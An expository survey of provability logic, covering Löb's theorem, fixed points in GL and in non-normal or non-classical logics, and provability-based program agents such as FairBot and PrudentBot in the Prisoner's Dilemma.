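# Provability fixed points in non-normal, many-valued and paraconsistent modal logics, and what they mean for agents that cooperate by proof

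## Provability, self-reference and three questions about fixed points

Provability logic is the part of modal logic that treats "it is provable that" as an operator, written □ (box), and studies the laws this operator obeys. It grew out of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931. Its best-known results concern self-referential sentences, called fixed points, such as a sentence equivalent to the statement that it has no proof. Logicians have a complete theory of these fixed points for ordinary arithmetic, and over the past decade or so researchers have used it to design computer programs that cooperate because they can prove things about each other. What such programs do depends on which fixed points exist and which are provable, and both can change when the underlying logic does.

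### How arithmetic expresses provability

Peano arithmetic, the usual axiom system for the natural numbers, has no symbols for formulas or proofs, so Gödel gave every formula A a code number, ⌜A⌝. A proof is a finite list of formulas, so it has a code number too. Checking whether the number p codes a correct proof of the formula with code x is a mechanical calculation that can be expressed in arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes the resulting formula as Proof(p, x). Prov(x) is short for ∃p Proof(p, x), which means that some number codes a proof of the formula with code x. More generally, a provability predicate for a theory is any arithmetical formula true of exactly the codes of the theory's theorems. A single theory has many provability predicates, which causes considerable difficulty below.

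Self-reference comes from a result known as the diagonal lemma. For any formula C(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence B such that arithmetic proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝). To build B, take the computable function d that turns the code of a formula E(x) into the code of E(⌜E⌝), the sentence one gets by putting E's own code in place of x. Now let E(x) be the formula C(d(x)), and let B be E(⌜E⌝). Written out, B is C(d(⌜E⌝)). But d(⌜E⌝) is the code of E(⌜E⌝), which is B itself, and arithmetic can carry out that calculation, so it proves B ↔ C(⌜B⌝). (If the language has no symbol for d, a formula that represents d does the same work.)

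The construction does not depend on what C means, so it works for "x is provable", "x is not provable" and even "x is an even number". Gödel applied it to unprovability and obtained a sentence G with G ↔ ¬Prov(⌜G⌝). If arithmetic proved G, it would also prove Prov(⌜G⌝), since it can verify any actual proof, and therefore ¬G. So if arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove G, and G is therefore true.

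### Henkin's question and Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked whether a sentence that instead expresses its own provability is provable or independent (neither provable nor refutable). Gödel's argument doesn't help here, because neither answer is obviously contradictory. Halbach and Visser (2014), in *The Henkin Sentence*, point out that some fixed points are trivial, since any theorem, such as 0 = 0, is provably equivalent to the statement that it is provable. Henkin was asking about sentences that are not obviously theorems.

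Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on the formula used to express provability. He required only that arithmetic prove the formula of all theorems and of nothing else. Henkin found a simple example that meets this requirement, and Grabmayr, Halbach and Ye (2023) work through it in *Varieties of Self-Reference in Metamathematics*. The example uses a term t that denotes the code of the sentence "t ≠ t and Prov(t)", and defines a new predicate Prov\*(x) as "x ≠ t and Prov(x)". Prov\* excludes only the sentence coded by t, which is a contradiction, so it still picks out exactly the theorems. But that sentence is Prov\*(t), so it ascribes Prov\* to itself, and arithmetic refutes it. If Prov is well behaved, applying the usual diagonal construction to Prov\* instead gives a provable sentence.

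Henkin was not satisfied. In a review of 1954 he objected that a predicate of this sort expresses a different proposition, one that merely happens to be true of the same formulas. The answer that logicians now accept came from Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, which replaced Kreisel's standard with conditions on how the predicate behaves. In their modern form there are three. With □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), they are:

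- necessitation: if arithmetic proves A, it proves □A;
- distribution: arithmetic proves □(A→B) → (□A→□B);
- axiom 4: arithmetic proves □A → □□A.

Logicians call a provability predicate standard when it meets all three conditions. Löb's theorem holds for every such predicate: if arithmetic proves □A→A, then it proves A. This answers Henkin's question, because if h ↔ □h is a theorem, then so is □h→h, and therefore h. Every Henkin sentence for a standard predicate is thus provable. Löb first argued only for Henkin sentences. The referee suggested the general statement, and Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) contains a computer-checked version of Löb's theorem, derived from the same conditions.

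Peano arithmetic can prove □A→A only when it already proves A. The theorem surprises most people, because □A→A means only that A holds if it is provable, and everything Peano arithmetic proves is in fact true. Nogina (2014), in *On Logic of Formal Provability and Explicit Proofs*, explains the theorem in terms of models. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in models with non-standard numbers, which are extra objects beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. In some of these models, a non-standard number satisfies the formula for "codes a proof of A" although no real proof of A exists, and there □A can hold while A fails.

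Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is ⊥, a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. In this case □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which states that arithmetic is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ⊥. A consistent arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency, at least when that consistency is expressed with a standard provability predicate.

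### The logic GL and its frames

Löb's conditions involve only □ and the propositional connectives, so one can drop the arithmetic and study them as a modal logic. The logic that results is GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its axioms are all propositional tautologies, the distribution axiom, and Löb's axiom

□(□A→A) → □A,

which is Löb's theorem in a form that arithmetic itself proves. Its rules are modus ponens (from A and A→B, infer B) and necessitation (from a proof of A, infer □A). Axiom 4 follows from these, by an argument of Dick de Jongh's. Given □A, distribution and necessitation yield □(□(A∧□A) → (A∧□A)); Löb's axiom turns this into □(A∧□A), and □□A follows. Oddly, the modal form of Löb's principle first appeared in print in a 1963 paper by Smiley on the logical basis of ethics, which did not consider arithmetic at all.

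Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures all the modal laws of provability. GL proves a modal formula exactly when Peano arithmetic proves every sentence that results from replacing the formula's letters with arithmetical sentences and its box with Prov. This is useful in practice because GL, unlike arithmetic, is decidable, so a computer can determine whether any given formula is a theorem.

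The method of settling it uses Kripke frames. A frame is a set of points, called worlds, with a relation that specifies which worlds are accessible from which. A formula □A is true at a world when A is true at every world accessible from it. Löb's axiom is valid on a frame exactly when the relation is transitive and conversely well-founded, which means that no path through accessible worlds continues forever. Such a frame has no loops, and every path stops at an end world, from which no world is accessible. At an end world, □A is true for every A, even ⊥, because there is no accessible world where A could fail. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that GL proves exactly the formulas valid on these frames, and that finite trees suffice to test them.

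### Equations and their solutions

On such a frame, a self-referential sentence becomes an equation that one can solve by working outwards from the end worlds. Two examples are p ↔ ¬□p, the modal form of Gödel's sentence, and p ↔ □p, the form of Henkin's. If the worlds form a chain, with the end world at rank 0 and every world having access to all those of lower rank, then □p is true at rank 0 whatever p is, which fixes p there. The value of p at rank 0 then determines the value of □p at rank 1, and so on up the chain. An article on LessWrong computes solutions in this way, and the values for these two equations are as follows.

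| Rank of world | □⊥ | p, if p ↔ ¬□p | p, if p ↔ □p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true |
| 1 | false | true | true |
| 2 and above | false | true | true |

The solution of Gödel's equation is true exactly where □⊥ is false, so it is ¬□⊥. The solution of Henkin's equation is true everywhere, so it is ⊤. One can check both inside GL. Gödel's equation requires ¬□⊥ ↔ ¬□¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ ↔ □¬□⊥. The left-to-right direction holds because a contradiction implies everything. The right-to-left direction is Löb's axiom with ⊥ for A, since ¬□⊥ is the same as □⊥→⊥. For Henkin's equation, ⊤ ↔ □⊤ follows from necessitation. In arithmetical terms, every Gödel sentence is equivalent to the statement that arithmetic is consistent, and every Henkin sentence is a theorem.

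Two theorems from the mid-1970s show that the pattern in these examples is general. A formula A(p) is modalised in p when every occurrence of p lies under a box. De Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved that every such formula has a fixed point, a formula B whose letters all occur in A(p) and do not include p, such that GL proves B ↔ A(B). Most known proofs give an algorithm for finding B. Claudio Bernardi, and also de Jongh and Sambin, proved that the solution is unique up to provable equivalence in GL. For example, the equation p ↔ □(p→q), which has a second letter, has the solution □q. Checking this requires proving □q ↔ □(□q→q), which is Löb's axiom together with its easy converse.

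The restriction to modalised formulas is needed because every sentence solves p ↔ p and none solves p ↔ ¬p. Loops in a frame can cause similar failures even when the formula is modalised. In a frame whose only world is accessible from itself, □p has the same value as p, so Henkin's equation has two solutions and Gödel's has none.

### Existence, definability and uniqueness

Three questions about fixed points are easy to confuse in GL but have separate answers in other logics. Does arithmetic contain a sentence that satisfies the fixed-point equation? Can a modal formula express that sentence without self-reference? Are all sentences that satisfy the equation equivalent?

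The diagonal lemma shows that the fixed points exist. When p occurs only under boxes, A(p) translates into an arithmetical condition on the code of p, and the lemma supplies a sentence equivalent to the claim that its own code meets that condition. The lemma doesn't depend on Löb's conditions, so it holds for every provability predicate. For a non-standard predicate of ordinary arithmetic, "the fixed points fail" can therefore only mean that the modal logic has no formula for them, that there are several inequivalent fixed points, or that Löb's theorem no longer makes the Henkin sentences provable.

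All three losses occur with a predicate that J. Barkley Rosser introduced in 1936. A sentence A is Rosser-provable when it has a proof and no proof of ¬A has an equal or smaller code number. In a consistent theory, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the usual theorems, because no theorem's negation has a proof. But the condition on ¬A changes what arithmetic can prove about the predicate. Peano arithmetic proves ¬□⊥ when □ stands for Rosser provability (*Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, 2019). So □⊥→⊥ is a theorem and ⊥ is not, and Löb's theorem fails. Therefore no Rosser predicate satisfies both distribution and axiom 4.

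Since ¬□⊥ is a theorem, so is ⊥ ↔ □⊥, which means that ⊥ solves Henkin's equation p ↔ □p, as ⊤ already did. The equation now has a provable solution and a refutable one. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) reports Taishi Kurahashi's result that the equation also has independent solutions for some Rosser predicates but not for others. An independent Henkin sentence satisfies its equation but is not provable from the axioms. This is a different failure from having no solution, and the difference is important for a program that acts only on what it can prove.

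Fixed points may also fail to be definable. According to *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* (2022), the modal logic of one Rosser predicate is exactly KD, which consists of distribution, necessitation and the axiom ¬□⊥. In KD, □⊤ is equivalent to ⊤ and □⊥ to ⊥, so every formula without propositional letters reduces to ⊤ or ⊥. Neither solves p ↔ ¬□p, because the right-hand side is false when p is ⊤ and true when p is ⊥. A formula with letters cannot solve it either, since replacing every letter with ⊤ would give a solution without letters. Arithmetic must still have a Gödel sentence for this predicate, but KD cannot express it.

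A unique fixed point also need not be definable. Van Benthem's *An Abstract Look at the Fixed-Point Theorem for Provability Logic* gives an example of de Jongh's that replaces the box with an operator MOST, meaning "in most accessible worlds". On the natural numbers, with the smaller numbers accessible from each number, the equation p ↔ MOST ¬p has only one solution, which is true at the odd numbers and false at the even ones. No formula in the modal language with MOST defines "odd". Uniqueness may also depend on the equation. Halbach and Visser cite results about a predicate of Solomon Feferman's that, like Rosser's, has consistency built in. According to these results, the predicate has infinitely many inequivalent Henkin sentences but, under natural assumptions, only one Gödel sentence.

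Outside arithmetic, fixed points may not exist. *Fixed points in abstract provability structures* (Kumasaka and Kurahashi, 2026) studies ordered sets with one operation for provability and another for refutability, but no diagonal lemma. In the smallest example, the refutability operation swaps the only two elements, ⊤ and ⊥. A Gödel sentence would have to be unchanged by the swap, so none exists. Another structure, with four elements, has two Gödel sentences. Kumasaka and Kurahashi also construct a structure in which an abstract form of Löb's theorem holds but there is no Gödel sentence, so Löb's theorem does not guarantee fixed points outside GL.

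### What other logics change

GL is a normal modal logic, so it has both distribution and necessitation. A non-normal logic lacks at least one of them, and without distribution, A→B and A can both be provable when B is not. Many-valued logics add truth values between true and false, and designate which values count as holding. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction does not entail everything, so a proof of one contradiction does not make every sentence provable.

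*Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics* (2016) changes the rules for handling premises by dropping contraction, the principle that one may use a premise more than once. Its modal system keeps axiom 4 and stipulates that fixed points exist. In this system, the second incompleteness theorem fails, and the Gödel and Henkin equations each have infinitely many solutions. So the existence of fixed points does not guarantee that they behave as they do in GL.

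### The Prisoner's Dilemma between programs

The application to cooperation starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. A common choice of payoffs, with the row player's first, is this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two players who reason this way both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each.

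The situation changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes a simple case, IsMeBot, which cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies cooperate. If one player instead submits a program that defects against IsMeBot, IsMeBot defects too, and that player's payoff drops from 2 to 1. Neither player can gain by submitting a different program, so the pair is what Moshe Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. But it is very fragile. Adding a comment to one copy makes both defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

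A more robust program would look at what its opponent does and ignore how the code is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops this idea with provability logic. Its best-known agent, FairBot, cooperates exactly when it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, "FairBot cooperates" is therefore a Henkin sentence, and the two copies cooperate exactly when that sentence is provable.

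## Writing agents as modal equations and solving them in GL

When players submit programs instead of choosing moves, they are in effect playing a larger game. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) starts from a set of programs in which any two halt and output a move after reading each other's code. Each pair of programs therefore produces a pair of moves, which determines the players' payoffs. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this larger game. The set includes programs that ignore their input, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

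IsMeBot is usually called CliqueBot. Howard and McAfee both proposed it in the 1980s, well before Tennenholtz. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues note in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that Howard wrote it in BASIC and McAfee as a formula of recursion theory. These two versions would defect against each other even though they implement the same idea. A CliqueBot with a list of approved programs could cooperate with more programs, but its programmer would have to anticipate each one.

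### Agents as arithmetical formulas

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* replaces programs with formulas, which are easier to prove things about. An agent X is an arithmetical formula with one free variable. Substituting the code number of another agent Y for the variable gives a sentence, X(Y). X cooperates with Y if this sentence is true of the natural numbers and defects if it is false, even when Peano arithmetic (PA) can neither prove nor refute the sentence.

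The main agents are these four:

| Agent | Cooperates with X exactly when this is true |
|---|---|
| CooperateBot (CB) | ⊤ |
| DefectBot (DB) | ⊥ |
| FairBot (FB) | □X(FB) |
| PrudentBot (PB) | □X(PB) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DB)) |

A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs, but according to *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, a FairBot with a limit on proof length still cooperates with a copy of itself if the limit is large enough.

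PrudentBot cooperates when there is a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and a proof in PA+1 that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥ ("PA is consistent"). Proving A in PA+1 amounts to proving ¬□⊥ → A in PA, so PrudentBot's formula can use the same box for both proofs. PA+2 in turn adds the axiom ¬□□⊥ ("PA+1 is consistent"), and so on.

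The DefectBot test is there because FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could have defected and got 3. *Robust Cooperation* argues, with a deliberately silly example, that this does not count in FairBot's favour. Someone with a cold would prefer to stay at home, but the virus could in principle mutate into something much worse, and the payoffs can be arranged so that the two are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the virus as CooperateBot. Nobody concludes that the person should go out and infect their friends to repay the virus for not mutating. If the person cared about the virus's welfare, the payoffs would be different and the game might no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

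FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. An agent X is a modal agent of rank 0 if there is a modal formula φ(p), with every p under a box, such that PA proves X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X)) for every agent Z. A modal agent of higher rank can also depend on how Z plays against fixed modal agents of lower rank. FairBot has rank 0, with the formula □p. PrudentBot has rank 1, because it refers to the opponent's move against DefectBot.

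### Solving a match

To find the outcome of a match, we give each player's move a letter and write down the equation from that player's definition. If an agent refers to a third party, we solve the match with the third party first and substitute the answer. This leaves a system of equations, such as a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, in which every unknown is under a box. Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* extends the fixed-point theorem to such systems by eliminating one unknown at a time, which gives solutions that contain no letters.

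One can calculate the solutions rank by rank on the chains of worlds from the previous section. The method works for every such system because, as Boolos (2010) observes in *The fixed point theorem*, a formula modalised in p is a truth-functional compound of boxed formulas and letters other than p, and the boxed formulas depend only on lower ranks.

The calculation always ends. As the rank rises, a boxed formula can change only once, from true to false, because a world where the formula inside the box fails remains accessible from all higher worlds. If no boxed formula changes between one rank and the next, nothing changes at any later rank. A system with n different boxed formulas therefore settles by rank n.

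The value on which a letterless formula settles at high ranks is also its truth value in the natural numbers. Every letterless formula is equivalent in GL to a truth-functional compound of sentences of the form □ⁿ⊥, where □ⁿ⊥ is ⊥ with n boxes in front. On a chain, □ⁿ⊥ is true at the ranks below n and false from rank n upwards. In the natural numbers, every □ⁿ⊥ is false. PA does not prove ⊥, so □⊥ is false. PA proves only truths, so it does not prove □⊥ either, which makes □□⊥ false, and so on. At high enough ranks, all the □ⁿ⊥ in a given compound are also false, so the compound has the same value there as in the natural numbers.

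LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that solves matches efficiently. For each pair of agents they define, some theory PA+n proves what the two do, since PA+n refutes □ᵏ⊥ for every k up to n. Duclaux and colleagues report that Berns (2026) has also formalised modal agents in the proof assistant Lean.

### Four matches

Take two FairBots first, possibly with different code. If a is the first one's move and b the second one's, then

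a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a.

At rank 0 both boxes are true, so a and b are true. This makes both boxes true at rank 1, and the same happens at every later rank, so the solution is a = b = ⊤ and both agents cooperate. Mutual defection, where each FairBot fails to find a proof and so defects, is not a solution, because a = b = ⊥ would require PA to prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥, and hence its own consistency.

Against DefectBot, b is ⊥, so the equation for FairBot's move is a ↔ □⊥. Thus a is true at rank 0 and false from rank 1 on, so FairBot defects. PA cannot prove that FairBot defects, because this is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA, which PA+1 has as an axiom.

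This is why PrudentBot uses PA+1. Let a be FairBot's move against PrudentBot and b PrudentBot's move against FairBot. Since FairBot's move against DefectBot is □⊥, the equations are

a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬□⊥).

The last conjunct is the box of a tautology, so it is a theorem by necessitation, which leaves b ↔ □a. The match is the same as the one between two FairBots, so both agents cooperate. PrudentBot's match with itself works out the same way, because its move against DefectBot is also equivalent to □⊥.

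If PrudentBot looked for both proofs in PA, the last conjunct of its equation would be □¬□⊥, which is equivalent to □⊥ by Löb's axiom, and the equation would become b ↔ □a ∧ □⊥. Then b would be false from rank 1 up and a from rank 2 up, so both agents would defect. This happens because everything counts as provable at rank 0, so FairBot cooperates there even with DefectBot. A box covers all lower ranks, including rank 0, unless the condition ¬□⊥ excludes rank 0. In the comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, a post about agents that rely on a different lemma, the post's writer also explains that assuming consistency in the actual world is not enough, because PrudentBot needs it in the worlds where it evaluates what its opponent would do.

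CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, including DefectBot, so PrudentBot's move against it is

b ↔ □⊤ ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ⊥).

The first conjunct is a theorem. The formula inside the other box is equivalent to □⊥, so b is equivalent to □□⊥. This is true at ranks 0 and 1 and false at all higher ranks, so PrudentBot defects and gets 3. PA+2 proves that it defects.

| Rank of world | FairBot v. FairBot: both moves | FairBot's move v. DefectBot | FairBot v. PrudentBot: both moves | PrudentBot's move v. CooperateBot |
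|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | true |
| 1 | true | false | true | true |
| 2 and above | true | false | true | false |
| Actual move | cooperate | defect | cooperate | defect |

The remaining matches take a line each. The next table gives the payoffs to the agent named at the left, on the scale used earlier.

| | v. CooperateBot | v. DefectBot | v. FairBot | v. PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
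| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Within this small group, no agent does better than PrudentBot against any opponent.

*Robust Cooperation* proves that PrudentBot needs its reference to a third party, because no agent of rank 0 can provably cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Suppose that X has rank 0, with formula φ(p), and that PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot's move against X is □X(FB), so X(FB) is equivalent to φ(□X(FB)). By necessitation PA proves □X(FB), which is therefore equivalent to ⊤, so PA proves φ(⊤). This is X's move against CooperateBot, so X cooperates with CooperateBot too. A rank 0 agent looks only at how its opponent plays against it, so once it can prove that FairBot will cooperate, it cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot.

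### What each result needs

FairBot's definition refers to FairBot, so we need to show that such an agent exists. The diagonal lemma supplies an arithmetical formula that satisfies the definition, and Kleene's recursion theorem does the same for programs by letting a program use its own code. The equations for a match must also have a solution, and the boxes are essential for guaranteeing one. If one agent copied its opponent's actual move and the other did the opposite, the equations would be a ↔ b and b ↔ ¬a, which have no solution. Two copiers would have two solutions, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge studied strategies that depend directly on each other's moves, and *Robust Cooperation* points out that many interesting cases in that setting have several fixed points or none.

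The outcome of a match between modal agents depends only on their modal formulas, because PA proves that any two solutions of a modalised equation are equivalent. Two programmers could write FairBot in different languages and with different code numbers for formulas, and their programs' moves would still satisfy the same equations. *Robust Cooperation* also proves that modal agents respond only to their opponents' behaviour. If PA proves that Y and Z play alike against every agent, then it also proves that a modal agent X makes the same move against both. CliqueBot lacks this property, so it is not a modal agent.

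With Rosser's provability predicate, FairBot's equation against its copy, p ↔ □p, no longer has a unique solution. The rule "cooperate exactly when there is a proof that the opponent cooperates" would then not determine what two copies do, and the outcome could depend on how the self-referential sentence is constructed.

Löb's theorem is what produces cooperation. Vladimir Slepnev was the first to prove that FairBot cooperates with itself, and the argument for two different FairBots has four steps:

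1. From the definitions, PA proves □b → a and □a → b.
2. Therefore PA proves (□a ∧ □b) → (a ∧ b).
3. A proof of a ∧ b yields proofs of a and of b, so PA proves □(a ∧ b) → (□a ∧ □b), and with step 2, □(a ∧ b) → (a ∧ b).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves a ∧ b.

The argument uses only one direction of each FairBot's definition, that it cooperates if it can prove its opponent cooperates. The argument also works when the two agents search for proofs in different theories, as long as both theories prove everything PA proves and PA can verify this. *Robust Cooperation* gives the example of a FairBot that uses PA+1 and another that uses PA plus the axiom □⊥. These theories contradict each other, but the two FairBots still cooperate.

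An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate only when PA proves that the opponent cooperates, so they are unexploitable if PA is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states a narrower assumption, that PA proves only truths about what the programs in question output.

Consistency alone does not protect FairBot from exploitation. PA with the axiom □⊥ is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, but the axiom is false. An opponent whose move is □⊥ whatever agent it faces therefore always defects. A FairBot that uses this theory still cooperates with its copy, but it can also prove that this opponent cooperates, so it cooperates and is exploited. Consistency is enough if the opponent is a program that halts, because the theory can then verify the opponent's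 actual move by calculation, and a false proof that the opponent cooperates would make the theory inconsistent.

Unexploitability also makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. Against an unexploitable agent, an opponent that cooperates gets at most 2, and one that defects gets 1. Two unexploitable agents that cooperate with each other get 2 each, so neither player can gain by submitting a different agent. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* describes FairBot against PrudentBot as a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning the players cannot both do better even by changing their programs together. The original Prisoner's Dilemma has no such equilibrium.

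### Why no modal agent is best

PrudentBot does well against the other three agents, but it is not optimal among arbitrary agents. For any agent X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with every agent except X, so no agent gets the highest possible payoff against every opponent.

Even when the opponents are restricted to modal agents, no modal agent does at least as well as another against all of them, unless the two behave identically. TrollBot, for example, cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. Its move is ⊤ against CooperateBot and □□⊥ against FairBot or PrudentBot, so CooperateBot gets 2 from it and the other two get 1. More generally, *Robust Cooperation* reports that if two modal agents X and Y differ in their play against some modal agent, then some modal agent cooperates with X and defects against Y. X gets at least 2 from this opponent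 and Y at most 1, whatever X and Y play in reply.

Arbital's *Modal combat* says that PrudentBot dominates FairBot, which conflicts with this result. A comment on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent, here called N, that is a less contrived counterexample than TrollBot-style opponents. N cooperates with X exactly when □□X(N) is true. Applying soundness twice shows that N is unexploitable, and N cooperates with itself and with FairBot. But N cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □□⊥ is true, so PrudentBot cooperates with N only if PA+1 proves ¬□□⊥. That statement is the consistency of PA+1 itself, which PA+1 cannot prove. PrudentBot therefore defects against N, and N defects in return, so PrudentBot gets 1 where FairBot gets 2.

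A PrudentBot that uses PA+2 for the DefectBot test would cooperate with N and would still exploit CooperateBot, against which its move would be □□□⊥. *Robust Cooperation* recommends stronger theories for this reason, since they let the agent cooperate with more partners without making it less safe. But a PrudentBot using PA+2 fails in the same way against an agent like N with three boxes, and so on up the hierarchy.

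The agents WaitFairBot_K, one for each number K, generalise the difficulty:

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)).

Every modal agent X that defects against DefectBot fails to achieve mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot_K when K is large enough. *Robust Cooperation* only sketches a proof, but evaluating the agents on a chain shows why. Up to rank K, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone, so it is indistinguishable from DefectBot. If K is large, X has settled on defection by rank K. From rank K+1 on, WaitFairBot_K requires X to cooperate at rank K, and X does not, so WaitFairBot_K defects at every rank. FairBot fails even for K = 0, because WaitFairBot_0 cooperates only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove that.

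Testing only against modal opponents also hides differences between agents. JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so it makes the same move as FairBot against every opponent. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, since modal agents treat it as they treat FairBot. But a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact code can exploit JustBot, because PA proves that the program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with the program while the program defects.

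*Robust Cooperation* left open whether a weaker but still interesting standard of optimality exists. It suggested that PrudentBot may be good enough for the modal agents likely to be met in practice, assuming that agents like TrollBot and JustBot do not arise naturally. But a later note on Arbital's *Modal combat* page says the evidence points away from any deeply useful form of optimality for modal agents.

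## Checking a logic against the steps of Löb's proof

FairBot cooperates with its copy because Löb's theorem turns a proof of □A→A into a proof of A. To find out whether it would still cooperate in another logic, we can check whether that logic allows each step of the theorem's proof. Textbook proofs often combine several propositional steps, which is harmless in classical logic. In a weaker logic, the result can depend on a single one of these steps, so the proof below lists them separately.

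### The proof, line by line

Suppose that a theory proves □A→A. The proof uses a sentence L equivalent to □L→A, or "if L is provable, then A". If the theory proved L, it would also prove □L, and from L and □L it would get A. The theory can formalize this argument, so it proves □L→□A. With □A→A, this gives □L→A, which is equivalent to L, so the theory proves L. By the argument above, it then proves A. Löb's original proof follows the same order.

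Here is the whole derivation:

| Line | Theorem | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □A → A | assumption |
| 2 | L → (□L → A) | choice of L |
| 3 | (□L → A) → L | choice of L |
| 4 | □(L → (□L → A)) | necessitation, from 2 |
| 5 | □L → □(□L → A) | distribution and modus ponens, from 4 |
| 6 | □(□L → A) → (□□L → □A) | distribution |
| 7 | □L → (□□L → □A) | transitivity, from 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □□L → (□L → □A) | permutation, from 7 |
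| 9 | □L → □□L | axiom 4 |
| 10 | □L → (□L → □A) | transitivity, from 9 and 8 |
| 11 | □L → □A | contraction, from 10 |
| 12 | □L → A | transitivity, from 11 and 1 |
| 13 | L | modus ponens, from 12 and 3 |
| 14 | □L | necessitation, from 13 |
| 15 | A | modus ponens, from 14 and 12 |

Transitivity gives B→D from B→C and C→D. Permutation swaps two premises, turning B→(C→D) into C→(B→D). Contraction merges two uses of the same premise, turning B→(B→C) into B→C. Graham Priest gives a nearly identical derivation in Inference (2021) and argues that blocking it requires giving up either contraction or modus ponens.

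Contraction is the easiest step to miss. Line 10 has the premise □L twice because we use it once to get □(□L→A) in line 5 and again to get □□L in line 9. Classical logic lets us use a premise as often as we like, so most presentations go straight to line 11.

No line of the proof uses explosion, the principle that a contradiction entails everything, so a paraconsistent logic can still prove Löb's theorem. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry's Paradox* (2017) reports that a number of prominent paraconsistent logics do not block Curry's paradox, which arises when L is about truth instead of provability.

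The proof does not use weakening either. Relevant logics, which require a premise to contribute to its conclusion, reject weakening but usually keep contraction. In such a logic two theorems h and k need not be equivalent, since the step from k to h→k is an instance of weakening. Henkin's equation p ↔ □p may then have several inequivalent solutions. But if the logic allows all fifteen lines of the proof, every solution is provable, so FairBot cooperates with its copy whichever solution its programmer constructed.

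### The checklist

The proof needs each principle only in particular cases, and a logic that rejects the general principle may still accept those cases.

| Check | Lines | What the proof needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 2, 3 | a sentence L equivalent to □L→A |
| Necessitation | 4, 14 | a box in front of two theorems, L→(□L→A) and L |
| Distribution | 5, 6 | □ distributes over L→(□L→A) and over □L→A |
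| Axiom 4 | 9 | □L → □□L |
| Transitivity | 7, 10, 12 | conditionals that are theorems can be chained |
| Permutation | 8 | the premises □L and □□L can change places |
| Contraction | 11 | two uses of the premise □L count as one |
| Modus ponens | 5, 13, 15 | if B and B→C are theorems, so is C |

If a logic passes every check for every A, then Löb's rule holds in it, all its Henkin sentences are provable, and FairBot cooperates with its copy.

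The first check, that the fixed-point sentence L exists, is easy to forget because arithmetic always passes it, by the diagonal lemma. A purely modal logic may have no such sentence. Even computer-checked proofs about arithmetic need to treat this assumption separately. *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* describes a formalisation in which a general account of provability was not enough to derive the incompleteness theorems until a general account of diagonalisation was added. Kurahashi (2019) points out in *A note on derivability conditions* that necessitation is automatic for provability predicates. For a predicate of ordinary arithmetic, that leaves only distribution and axiom 4 to check.

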